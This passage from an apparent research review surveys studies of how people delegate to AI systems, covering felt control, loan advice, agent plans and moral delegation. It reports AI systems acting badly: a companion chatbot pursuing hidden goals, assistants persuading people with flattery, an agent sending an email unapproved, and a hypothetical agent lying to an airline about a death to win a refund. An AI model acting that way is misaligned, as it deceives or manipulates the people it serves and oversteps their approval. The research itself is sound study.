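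The results suggest that the appeal of control depends on the kind of decision, and that it may be weak when the benefits of delegating are clear. They do not show that control loses its appeal in consequential decisions, because £1 is a trivial stake and the profits on offer were very far apart. Unlike the student forecasters, participants also had to delegate the decision to either the expert or the algorithm, so Schaap and colleagues measured whom people delegate to rather than whether they delegate.

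### Is a chat correction like a two-point adjustment?

In both cases, the system produces the result and the person changes part of it. People seem to want roughly this arrangement with AI agents. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) surveyed 64 students, most of them in computer science. Of these, 42% preferred to share control with an agent, 33% preferred to keep mostly manual control with occasional help, and only 6% preferred to delegate fully.

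Unlike a request to a chat agent, a two-point adjustment to a forecast always takes full effect. A participant who changed 60 to 62 submitted a prediction of 62, whereas the traveller in the Lisbon example who asked for a refundable ticket only made such a ticket more likely. The experiments were also designed so that forecasters knew the limits of their control, while a chat user rarely has any way of knowing how much a message will affect what an agent does.

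In other ways, chat can give people far more control than a two-point adjustment does. The traveller could reject an entire itinerary, and could tell the agent that the wedding might move, information it could not get any other way. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve a forecast when people have important information that the model lacks. Corrections in chat often supply such information, so they should improve results more often than adjustments to a student's predicted percentile do.

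The timing of the choice also matters. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes between consulting an AI, where the person edits or discards its suggestions, and delegating to it, where the person lets its output stand. By this definition, the traveller consulted the agent for nine messages and delegated in the tenth. The student forecasters committed to using the model before seeing any of its predictions, knowing only that they could adjust them later. They were more like someone who lets an agent start a long task unsupervised because they expect to be able to correct it along the way.

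A chat message is also hard to classify as process or outcome control. Technically it affects the process, because it only changes the model's input, but to the user it looks more like editing the outcome, since a new itinerary appears with the requested change. If people respond to that appearance, chat should increase delegation about as much as adjustable forecasts do, but the effect may be as weak as that of changing a model's inputs if they respond to how the control actually works.

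If people are also insensitive to the amount of control they have in chat, a developer could greatly reduce how much users' messages affect an agent's actions, perhaps without intending to, and users would delegate as much as before. These users might not know their control had been reduced, whereas the forecasters read about the two-point limit before accepting it.

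## Loan decisions made with a chat assistant or a dashboard

People who could adjust a model's forecasts typed a number into a box. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) instead compared chat with other interfaces to the same AI, using loan applications. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI, methods that show why a model gave a particular answer.) The experiment measured how often people accepted wrong advice, so it can show whether chat makes people rely on an AI too much. It cannot show whether felt control is the reason, because participants were not asked how much in control they felt.

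### One AI, five interfaces

He et al. recruited 306 people online to judge ten loan applications each. Every application listed eleven facts, such as the applicant's income, the loan size and whether the applicant had a credit history. Participants first decided on their own whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. They earned £4, plus 5p for each correct decision.

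The researchers picked the applications so that the AI was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot, 20 people who worked without the AI were right about 60% of the time. The advice was therefore worth considering, but anyone who always followed it would make three mistakes.

All participants received the same advice. They differed in how they could look into the AI's reasons:

- One group saw the AI's answer with no explanation.
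- A second group had a dashboard with a tab for each of five explanations. One explanation ranked the facts by their influence on the answer, for example, and another gave the smallest change to the application that would have reversed it.
- A third group got the same five explanations from a scripted chat assistant, by choosing questions from buttons and menus.
- A fourth group used a scripted chat that also tested their own reasons. Everyone in the study named the three facts that had mattered most to their first decision, and this assistant prompted people to compare their three with what mattered to the AI.
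- The last group could type anything they liked to an assistant run by the language model GPT-4, which selected explanations and put them into its own words.

Unlike the Lisbon traveller, whose messages changed the itinerary, these participants could not change the AI's advice with anything they typed. They had full control over the final decision on every application, but they differed in how well they used that control.

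### Giving up the right answer

The clearest differences were in a measure called relative self-reliance. It covers only the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI then gave the wrong answer:

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

A person would score 0.5 if they were right at first about two applications that the AI got wrong and then changed one of those answers.

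| Interface | Relative self-reliance | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Final decisions that were correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.57 | 74% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 86% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 0.23 | 89% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chat testing the user's reasons | 0.26 | 85% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Language-model chat | 0.11 | 89% | 63% | 62 minutes |

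At these averages, people who saw no explanations would keep 57 out of 100 correct answers that the AI contradicted. People with the dashboard would keep 29, those whose chat tested their reasons 26, and those with the scripted chat 23. People who chatted with the language model would keep only 11, although they spent almost three times as long on the study as those who saw no explanations.

The five groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, because people who followed the AI more often gave up more right answers but also corrected more of their own mistakes. Suppose a person working alone judges 60 of 100 applications correctly and the AI judges 70 correctly. The person is wrong and the AI right in 20 cases, and the reverse is true in 10. The average participant without explanations would correct 7 of those 20 mistakes and give up 4 of those 10 right answers, ending with 63 correct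 decisions. With the language-model chat, the average participant would correct about 10 mistakes and give up about 9 right answers, ending with 61.

The two totals are close, but the person without explanations overrules the AI in 6 of the 30 cases it gets wrong, while the person with the language-model chat overrules it in only 1. A lender that employs people to catch the AI's errors would lose most of that protection by giving them the chat, and might not notice from the overall accuracy.

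### How much of the difference comes from chat

The largest drop in the table, from 0.57 to 0.29, occurred with the dashboard, which involves no conversation. Neither the scripted chat nor the chat that tested people's reasons differed significantly from the dashboard in relative self-reliance, although the researchers had expected the latter to make people more critical. Only the language-model chat did significantly worse than the dashboard.

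That comparison was not planned in advance. He and colleagues preregistered their study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data so that they could not choose them to fit the results, but they added the language-model chat later as a follow-up. They recruited 61 more people for it, who may have differed from the other participants in ways unrelated to the interface. Each participant also had at most three chances to hold firm against wrong advice, so the individual scores are rough. The result needs a replication that plans the comparison from the start.

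The language-model chat also differed from the dashboard in content, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having a conversation from the effect of what the assistant wrote. People could ask the assistant for its opinion, and some asked whether the applicant was creditworthy. They also looked at different explanations, opening graphs of how a single fact affects the AI's answers 3.6 times each on average, compared with 13.5 times for users of the scripted chat. GPT-4 is also an old model by now, and a newer one might produce more convincing arguments for wrong advice, or it might flag doubtful advice more often.

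The paper's abstract is more favourable to chat than its results are. According to the abstract, chat can give users a better understanding of the AI and more trust in it than a dashboard can. But the researchers found no significant difference between the dashboard and the two scripted chats in how well people thought they understood the AI, or between the dashboard and any of the chats in how much people trusted it.

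The researchers also measured understanding objectively, by comparing the three facts each person named as most important with the AI's ranking. People who used the language-model chat, which gave them the most flexible way to ask about the AI's reasons, matched the ranking significantly less well than people who used the dashboard or a scripted chat.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an "illusion of explanatory depth", people's belief that they understand how something works much better than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how each one works. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices.

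In the loan study, this would mean that a person reads several clear explanations and feels they now know how the AI reaches its answers. When an answer contradicts their own judgment, they assume there is a good reason for it and that they would have noticed a bad one. A language model's fluent answers could strengthen this feeling of understanding without adding to what the person knows.

Users of the language-model chat understood the AI less well than other people did but found the explanations about as clear and useful. Across the study, people who thought the explanations had taught them which facts mattered were less likely to resist wrong advice (r = −0.29, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none).

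However, people who actually knew which facts mattered to the AI were also less likely to hold firm, with an equally strong correlation (r = −0.30), so an illusion of understanding can't explain this result. They may have adopted the AI's way of judging applications, including its mistakes, although they made more correct decisions overall (r = 0.33).

Researchers could test this better with the method used for zips and toilets. Before the final decision, they could ask some participants to write out why the AI reached its answer. If an illusion is the cause, these participants should become less sure that they understand the AI and more willing to reject its wrong advice.

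People who believe they understand a system could come to believe they control it, though the two beliefs are distinct. A loan officer who overestimates their understanding of an AI may also overestimate their ability to catch its errors, and so feel more in control of lending decisions than they are. The loan study did not measure this sense of control.

Earlier research found that people who look things up with a search engine become overconfident in their own knowledge, as if they had known the answers themselves. *Mind or Machine?* found in two experiments that conversational digital agents did not have this effect. An agent with humanlike features may even have made people less confident in their abilities than thinking on their own did. One explanation is that conversation makes it obvious that the knowledge is the agent's. By the same reasoning, an agent that seems like a separate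 person could make users feel less responsible for what it does, and therefore less in control of it.

### Persuasion without a feeling of control

An assistant may also talk people out of right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

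In one of the team's four experiments, some participants had a conversation and others saw only a hint that named an answer. The conversations were substantially more persuasive, but the hints contained no arguments, so a written paragraph of reasons might have worked as well as a chat. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most often associated with success.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always right persuaded them no more often (38%) than the one that was always wrong (48%).

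Many consequential decisions resemble the version without feedback. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In such cases, a persuasive assistant could lead people to rely on it more even if they didn't feel in control of it.

Chat does not always lead to worse decisions. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) again used the task of predicting bike rentals, but with a model they had deliberately weakened. All 42 participants saw the same graphs of how the model worked. Some could ask a chat assistant about the graphs, while others could read a fixed set of questions and answers. Both groups learned to predict more accurately than the model, with an average error of 99 rentals compared with the model's 121. The researchers found no difference between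 the groups in accuracy, understanding of the model or ability to identify its errors.

In that study, participants made only modest use of the assistant's help, and the researchers removed it before the predictions that counted. With 42 participants, the researchers could also have missed a fairly large difference. Still, their result suggests that the effect of a chat depends partly on its purpose. Their assistant helped people practise finding a model's mistakes, whereas the loan assistant explained advice that people were about to accept or reject.

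A chatbot built to explain may do better still. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) trained one on artificial conversations about explanations of image-recognition models. People who talked to it reported understanding and trusting the explanations more than people who studied written materials alone, and they could also use the explanations to work better with AI systems. These results fit the loan study's abstract better than its measurements. This chatbot may have explained more accurately than GPT-4 did, or its users may have had an easier task.

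### Who feels in control of a chat?

None of these experiments tested whether people feel more in control with chat than with another interface. In *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*, Liu, Ma and Yao (2026) came close to testing this. They showed 345 online MBA students a selection of noise-cancelling headphones as keyword search results, an AI-written summary or a chat with an AI. The students chose a product and rated the statement "I felt in control of the search process" on a 5-point scale.

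Students who felt more in control were more confident in their choice and readier to buy, even among those who found the system equally useful and easy to use. The relationship was weak. Each extra point of felt control went with 0.12 points more confidence, compared with 0.63 for each extra point of perceived usefulness. This gives some support to the claim that feeling in control makes people act on what an AI offers, but confidence may instead lead people to report more control.

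Liu and colleagues do not report whether felt control differed between the three interfaces, although their design would allow the comparison. Even that comparison would reveal little about steering, because the students read a ready-made dialogue instead of typing their own messages. The students found the dialogue no more conversational than the AI-written summary, but it did affect how they saw the system. With chat, 31% belonged to a group that regarded the system as an advisor, compared with 17% of those who saw keyword results. People usually expect an advisor to know more than they do, which could make them defer to it instead of feeling in charge.

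In an experiment reported in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), 12 people in Japan replied to work and university emails without AI, by writing prompts for an AI, and by answering questions from an AI, such as whether they would take on a new role. When they answered the AI's questions, they felt less control over the content of their replies, and less as if they had written the replies themselves, than with either other method.

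Typing an instruction may therefore feel more like control than picking from an AI's options. Yet people were most satisfied, and worked fastest, when they answered the AI's questions. They seem to have willingly given up some sense of control for less effort. If this is common, an interface could encourage delegation while making people feel less in control.

Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, found the opposite reaction to an AI's questions. Their Google DeepMind tool asks users about details of an image, story or video before creating it. All eight people who tried it rated the clarifying questions as giving them more agency than their usual AI tools. This was the only feature on which all eight agreed. However, they were colleagues of the researchers and compared the tool with their memory of other tools.

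The two studies may disagree because the tools asked their questions at different times. The email assistant asked before the user had written anything, so the assistant set the agenda. The creative tool asked after the user had described an idea. Even so, one user who chose from the creative tool's options at every step felt no ownership of the result and wasn't sure it was what they had originally wanted. Each of the tool's questions also had a "You Decide" option, so people could leave details to the AI during an exchange that made them feel more in charge.

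Clarifying questions can increase actual control as well as felt control, if the agent acts on the answers. A travel agent that asked "Does the ticket have to be refundable?" before searching would prompt the traveller to state a condition they might have forgotten.

Everyday users do not feel especially in control of chatbots. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students and frequent users. On average, they rated their feeling of control 3.33 out of 5 and their satisfaction 4.22. Fewer than half gave control a 4 or 5. People can evidently be satisfied with a chatbot without feeling firmly in control, which is a problem for any theory that explains the appeal of chat mainly by felt control.

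The survey also shows that people who were comfortable telling a chatbot that it was wrong tended to feel more in control (r = 0.30). Double-checking its information before acting on it had almost no connection with felt control (r = 0.06), even though checking improves oversight by helping users find wrong answers. The survey used one question for each habit and can't show whether the habit or the feeling came first.

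Over longer periods, people may feel that chatbots give them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports on interviews and observations of 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The users often linked their AI use to greater personal agency, and this feeling was an important reason they kept using it. However, this is a broad sense of being capable, which a person can get from a chatbot without believing that they control what it does.

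### Corrections that change nothing

Two studies used chatbots whose behaviour depended partly on things users did not know about. In both, some users thought the conversation had produced changes that something else had caused.

For *Trust and Perceived Control in Burnout Support Chatbots*, Degachi, Al Owayyed and Tielman (2023) built a chatbot that suggested three goals to help students and recent graduates cope with stress. Some participants could only accept or reject a goal, while others could also correct it. The researchers expected people who could correct goals to feel more in control. With 12 people in one group and 11 in the other, the data fitted this prediction and the prediction of no effect almost equally well. The chatbot also often misunderstood people, which may have affected their sense of control more than the option to correct goals did.

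The researchers presented the chatbot as learning from the conversation, but nothing a participant wrote could improve the next suggestion. The chatbot used each person's answers to a burnout questionnaire and always offered an irrelevant goal, then the most relevant one, then another irrelevant one. Even so, 13 of the 25 people who gave an opinion thought the suggestions had improved during the conversation.

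They were partly right, since the second goal was better than the first, but they were probably wrong to think their feedback had improved it. The timing may have misled them, as it did the students with the shared computer mouse. This is some of the most direct evidence of a positive control gap in chat, although it comes from a few people's answers to an open-ended question.

Degachi and colleagues also examined how felt control related to several kinds of trust. People who felt more in control were more likely to think the chatbot had their interests at heart (r = 0.45). Felt control was more weakly related to belief in the chatbot's competence (r = 0.29) and to general trust (r = 0.22), and the evidence for both was inconclusive. A feeling of control might therefore encourage delegation by making a system seem well-meaning, even to people who doubt its skill. The study didn't test this,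 because participants had no decision to delegate.

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) followed 22 adults who chatted for about a month with "Day", a companion chatbot. Before each session, a language model read the person's earlier conversations and wrote a psychological profile and a set of goals for Day. Participants didn't know about the goals. Day either kept exploring a subject in depth or changed the subject readily. The date alone determined which strategy it used, and 18 of the 22 people experienced both.

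Participants varied widely in how much control they felt. One, who knew something about how such systems work, said "I never felt like I wasn't in control". Another said she was "just responding to Day, who had more control". Half the participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. So conversation does not automatically make people feel in control, especially when the chatbot asks most of the questions.

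At the end, the researchers showed participants Day's profiles, goals and strategies, and all 22 came to see their conversations differently. One had believed that Day "learned I didn't want to go deeper", but Day was using the strategy that never went deeper with anyone. Three laughed at themselves for changing how they wrote to try to influence it. These people had overestimated their control over how deeply Day pursued a subject. They did have control over other things, because Day's replies always depended partly on their messages. Afterwards, 16 of the 22 still thought it had adapted to them.

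The evidence comes from interviews about friendly conversation, with no other interface for comparison. The stakes were also low. Twelve people acted on Day's suggestions, for instance by meditating or visiting a bookshop. A chatbot with hidden goals is an extreme case, but users of ordinary products are in a similar position because those products follow standing instructions from their developers.

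After learning about the strategies, 12 participants wanted to set limits on Day themselves, such as telling it to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired". They could have typed such a request during the month, but it would have competed with the hidden strategy, which Day received with every message.

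## Approving an agent's plan for bookings and payments

An agent that books trips and makes payments can show the user a plan before it acts. Approving a plan seems to give the user more control than typing a request and hoping the model follows it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this approach with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including a flight booking and a credit card payment. The agent acted in a simulation, so no real money was at risk. The researchers measured trust, confidence and mistakes, but not how much control people felt they had. Their results therefore show whether a chance to step in leads to effective oversight, but not whether people overestimated their control.

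### A plan, then its steps

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a weak model by today's standards. It first wrote a numbered plan with details under each main step. It then turned each main step, in order, into a single action, such as a command to book a specific flight.

The researchers had people take part in planning, execution, both or neither, with 60 to 64 people in each group. In planning, participants could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. In execution, they saw each proposed action in a chat window before it ran. They could approve it, type feedback and have the agent try again, or choose the action and fill in its details themselves. People who didn't take part in a stage had to accept what the agent produced there. Unlike users of some commercial agents, no one had a button for rejecting a whole plan. Participants earned an extra 5p for each good plan and each correct result.

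The table gives the quality of the plans on a 5-point scale and how often each group ended with a correct result.

| Task | Agent's plan | Plan after editing | Correct: no involvement | Correct: execution only | Correct: planning only | Correct: both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
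| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Return flight | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

People in a small pilot rated the currency exchange, card payment and repair as riskier than the other three tasks. The tasks they rated riskier were also the only ones with flawed plans, so the study can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan.

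On average, people's involvement did not significantly change how often the result was correct, because it helped with some tasks and hurt with others. A few people fixed the currency exchange by editing the plan, but others introduced errors into plans that were already right. The agent set the alarms correctly 95% of the time when left alone, but only 75% of the time when people edited its plan without supervising the steps.

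Supervising the steps helped most with the trip to Japan. The agent planned well but usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting participants check each action raised the success rate from 6% to only 23%. The flight booking, which is closest to the Lisbon example, went well without any help. Its success rates were slightly lower with human involvement, but this could be due to chance.

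The agent often failed even when the plan was top-quality, getting 235 of 717 such cases wrong, or about one in three. In nearly half of these failures it entered a wrong detail, and in nearly half it did not produce a usable command. Someone who approves a good plan has therefore checked only part of what determines the result.

Although they were working in a chat window, people who took part in execution more often set an action themselves (445 times) than typed feedback to the agent (254 times). One possible reason is that typed feedback only made the agent try again, whereas an action they set themselves ran as specified.

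People who could edit the plan found planning more mentally demanding, hurried and frustrating, and supervising the steps took more work than letting them run. One participant who found planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

### The dollar sale that never happened

The currency exchange shows how a plan can look fine and still fail. The user wanted to make two transactions, buying 10,000 euros with dollars and selling 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan had two main steps, which were to log in to the account and then to "conduct foreign exchange transactions". Under the second step, the agent listed both the purchase and the sale with the right amounts. The plan also included checks that each transaction had succeeded.

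The plan's wording covered everything the user asked for, but the agent could take only one action per main step, and step 2 contained both transactions. The agent logged in, bought the 10,000 euros and stopped. To get both transactions, the user had to split step 2 before execution began. A tutorial had explained the rule and how to split a step.

None of the 127 people who had to accept the plan got the right result. Half of them approved the agent's actions one at a time, but this gave them some control only over the purchase, because the plan had no step for the sale. Other people could fix the plan by editing it, yet only about one in eight of them ended up with both transactions.

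A similar problem could affect the Lisbon ticket. In this experiment, the agent's flight-booking command contained only a flight number and a cabin class. If the plan had said "book a refundable ticket", the traveller could have approved that step and the agent could still have sent a command that didn't specify a refundable ticket.

The TV repair failed in the opposite way. The plan's last step was to notify the user, but the agent had no action for doing that. When the agent reached this step, it submitted the repair request a second time.

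### Trust in plans that look right

After seeing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to give a correct outcome. In the group with no involvement, 89% trusted the faulty currency plan, and 87% trusted the correct flight plan. After the agent finished the currency task without making the sale, 52% of this group trusted the execution, as did 56% of the people who had approved each action.

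He and colleagues call trust "calibrated" when a person trusts a top-quality plan or distrusts a worse one. Trust in the plans was calibrated 50% or 51% of the time in all four groups. Three of the agent's six plans were top-quality, so a person who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 50%. Trust in the execution was calibrated 64% to 66% of the time, and again involvement made no significant difference.

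The study's central result is that taking part helped some people repair errors but did not make their trust match the outcomes. The researchers think the mismatch persisted because the plans were plausible, with a clear, logical structure and most of what the user had asked for.

The abstract confusingly says that users can "easily mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible. "Mistrust" normally means a lack of trust, but the body of the paper makes clear that the problem was misplaced trust. The wording misled Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), who describe the study in *Delegating or Doing?* as showing that people lose trust in such plans.

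The measure of calibration is too strict for some tasks. The card payment plan scored only 3 out of 5, so everyone who trusted it was counted as wrong. But the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time without help, so trusting the plan was fairly reasonable. The currency exchange is better evidence of misplaced trust, because the unedited plan never worked.

People with more experience with automated assistants trusted the agent more, and their trust in the execution was slightly less accurate (r = −0.20).

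People who edited plans were less confident in the planning, and people who supervised the steps were less confident in the execution. The group that could change nothing was the most confident at both stages. In contrast, adjusting a model's estimates of students' test scores made people more confident, as might be expected if taking part inflates their sense of control. Working through the details of a plan may have shown people how much could go wrong, even if they could not tell which plans would fail.

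### Asking before filing a travel request

A simpler safeguard is to have the agent ask for confirmation before it acts. Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, tested whether this makes people feel more in control. They recruited employed adults in Germany to arrange a business trip from Hamburg to Munich through a chat agent, playing an employee called Anna Schneider. For one group, the agent filed the travel request as soon as it had inferred the details from the conversation. For the other, it first listed the details and filed the request only after the user confirmed them. (The abstract gives 451 participants, but the analysis includes 462.)

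Afterwards, people rated statements such as "I could control how the tasks were done". The two groups did not differ significantly in felt autonomy, trust, ease of use, usefulness or how well they thought they understood the agent. When the researchers analysed all five ratings together, they found a small difference that barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.047).

The confirmation step gave people control, because they could catch a wrong date before the request went in. If it didn't make them feel more in control, then the people whose agent acted without asking had a larger control gap, because they felt about as much control but had less. One explanation is that typing the trip details had already made both groups feel in charge, but the study can't confirm this because everyone used chat.

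The result is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. The autonomy questions also covered matters unrelated to the agent's actions, such as whether people felt they could be themselves. Participants entered scripted details for a trip nobody would take, so they had little reason to care whether the agent asked first. The study did not measure delegation, since everyone had to use the agent.

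### Deleting records by chat

When people can either do a task themselves or hand it over, their choices are better evidence of delegation than their ratings. Dizon and colleagues gave 73 students 16 small tasks in a website's management system, such as editing a post, looking up a user or deleting an account. One group could use only the ordinary pages and buttons. A second group also had a chat agent that could do the same things. A third had both but was told to rely on the agent as much as possible.

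Students did not use the agent less for riskier operations, although the researchers had expected them to, especially for deletion, which destroys data. Students with access to the agent sent it about 39 messages per 100 tasks for both looking things up and deleting them, 35 for creating records, and 25 for updating them. These differences were not statistically significant.

Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive. They counted messages, which doesn't show how careful people were, since a student might have worded a deletion more cautiously than a search. The agent also took users to the affected page after a change, so they could see what it had done. Because the records were part of an experiment, deleting the wrong one would have had no consequences for the student. The study therefore shows how people treat an operation that is destructive in principle rather than one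 they would regret.

Differences between students accounted for about half the variation in how often they used the agent, much more than differences between tasks did. Some students who were told to rely on it hardly did. The researchers suggest that a general tendency to trust machines may explain this, but they did not measure trust or how much control students felt they had.

Convenience may also have encouraged delegation. Students who were told to rely on the agent averaged 5.7 clicks per task, compared with 10.0 for those without an agent, but were not significantly faster.

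### Beliefs about accuracy

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* provides the clearest evidence on why people delegate. In this experiment, 240 people made 7,200 choices between answering a question themselves and letting an AI answer for them. The questions came in three blocks, and the researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for spotting grammar errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. After each choice, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

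People delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in their own ability. When the researchers analyzed both together, each 10-point rise in believed accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, went with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and each 10-point rise in self-confidence went with about 14% lower odds.

In this experiment, people with more self-confidence were more likely to keep the task than delegate it. Self-confidence is close to feeling in command of the task, but participants could not steer this AI, so the experiment could not test whether feeling in command of the agent affects delegation.

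Participants' beliefs about accuracy were slow to change. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. For the first answer a person sees, the ideal change is:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) ÷ (n + 1)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and n is how many answers the person's belief is worth. Suppose a traveller thinks an agent is right 60% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen nine answers. One correct answer should raise the estimate by (1 − 0.6) ÷ 10, or 4 percentage points, and one wrong answer should lower it by 6. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only by about half as much, so this traveller would go up by 2 points or down by 3.

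Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI from one kind of task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI at the end of one block, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. The AI's actual accuracy in the earlier block made no further difference. Someone impressed by an agent's emails might therefore be more willing to let it book flights, even without having seen it book any.

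These choices had small but real consequences, because correct answers added to a bonus of up to £3. But participants learned of each mistake immediately and could answer the next question themselves. The Lisbon traveller might discover that the ticket was non-refundable only after the wedding moved, when it was too late to undo the booking.

### Regret over a sent email

People may feel differently about delegating an action after seeing an agent carry it out. In the main study in *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Their tasks were to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check which version of an assignment to submit. After each task, they rated the agent on several 5-point scales.

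Students trusted the agent less with the email than with the other tasks (an average of 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95) and more strongly wanted it to ask before acting (4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85). OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them first, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky.

The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret". People accept that the agent did the job competently but regret that it acted without their approval, which differs from the disappointment of trusting a system that makes a mistake. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, yet still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". The student seems to have expected one more chance to stop the email and to have learned only afterwards that there wasn't one. That would be a positive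 control gap, but the researchers did not ask students beforehand how much control they expected.

Dissatisfaction with the email itself may also have contributed to students' regret. The email was the result they regretted most, and they rated the agent's success at 3.70 for that task, compared with at least 4.30 for every other. Some regret arose without poor results, however. Eight students found a schedule useful but were surprised that the agent had saved it as a file without telling them.

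The researchers argue that students objected because the email was irreversible and reached another person, not simply because the stakes were high. Students wanted the agent to ask permission least often in the assignment check, which the researchers had classed as the task with the highest stakes. But in that task the agent only recommended a file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. The researchers acknowledge that the email task differed from the assignment check in several ways. The study therefore can't show that irreversibility alone explains the students' objections.

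These ratings also don't show that people hold back from delegating irreversible actions. The students had to use the agent to send the email, and they objected after it was sent. In the website experiment, where students could choose whether to use the agent, they used it for deletion about as often as for looking things up. People might readily delegate an irreversible action and regret it later, but only a study that measures both the choice and the regret could show this.

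### What people say they would hand over

Surveys cover decisions that researchers cannot easily stage, but they record only what people say they would do. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each participant read one short scenario from each of nine areas of life and rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

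Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. Personal finance averaged 2.07, but opinions were divided, with 17% of responses favouring handing over the entire task and 19% favouring handing over none of it. Across all areas, only 15% of responses favoured full automation.

People wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, expected to save money or had already used AI for the same task. How much they thought a task affected their own long-term well-being, or that of people they cared about, did not predict their preference. This doesn't show that people ignore consequences, because the analysis had already allowed for average differences between areas of life, including the large difference between travel and mental health.

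Wheeler and colleagues asked an open question about how people would want an AI to perform the task. They concluded that people often want it to do much of the work while a human stays involved or makes the final decision. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers did not ask how much control people would feel they had over the agent.

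However, only 8.8% of the answers that the researchers could classify included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did. By contrast, the students who had just watched OpenClaw send an email rated the statement that they preferred to approve important actions 4.60 out of 5 on average. The groups differed in age and background, and a direct question draws more agreement than an open one. But people may also take a final approval for granted and think to ask for it only after an agent has acted without one.

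## Moral decisions handed to an AI

People may delegate a booking or a payment to save effort. When a decision involves lying or affects other people, they may also delegate to feel less responsible for the result. This complicates the claim that feeling in control makes people delegate more, because someone who wants to avoid responsibility may prefer not to feel in control.

Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent to get a refund from the airline for a non-refundable ticket to Lisbon. The agent falsely writes that the traveller's father has died, and the airline pays. The traveller gets the money without having asked the agent to lie.

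### Reporting die rolls through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can let a machine choose the method. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

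In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program report for them. People instructed the program in one of three ways:

- With explicit rules, they stated which number it should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- With training data, they chose one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from. The reports were accurate in one set, sometimes too high in another, and always six in the third.
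- With a goal, they set a dial to one of seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The second study, with 801 people, was the same except that nobody had to use the program. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as they would in a chat.

| How people reported or gave instructions | Honest | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% | 152 and 205 |
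| Explicit rules | about 75% | 142 and 104 |
| Training data | about 50% | 150 and 103 |
| Goal | about 15% | 153 and 99 |
| Natural language | about 75% | 390 |

Where the table gives two numbers, they are for the first and second studies, which had very similar results. For the second study, the three rows with a program include only people who chose to use it.

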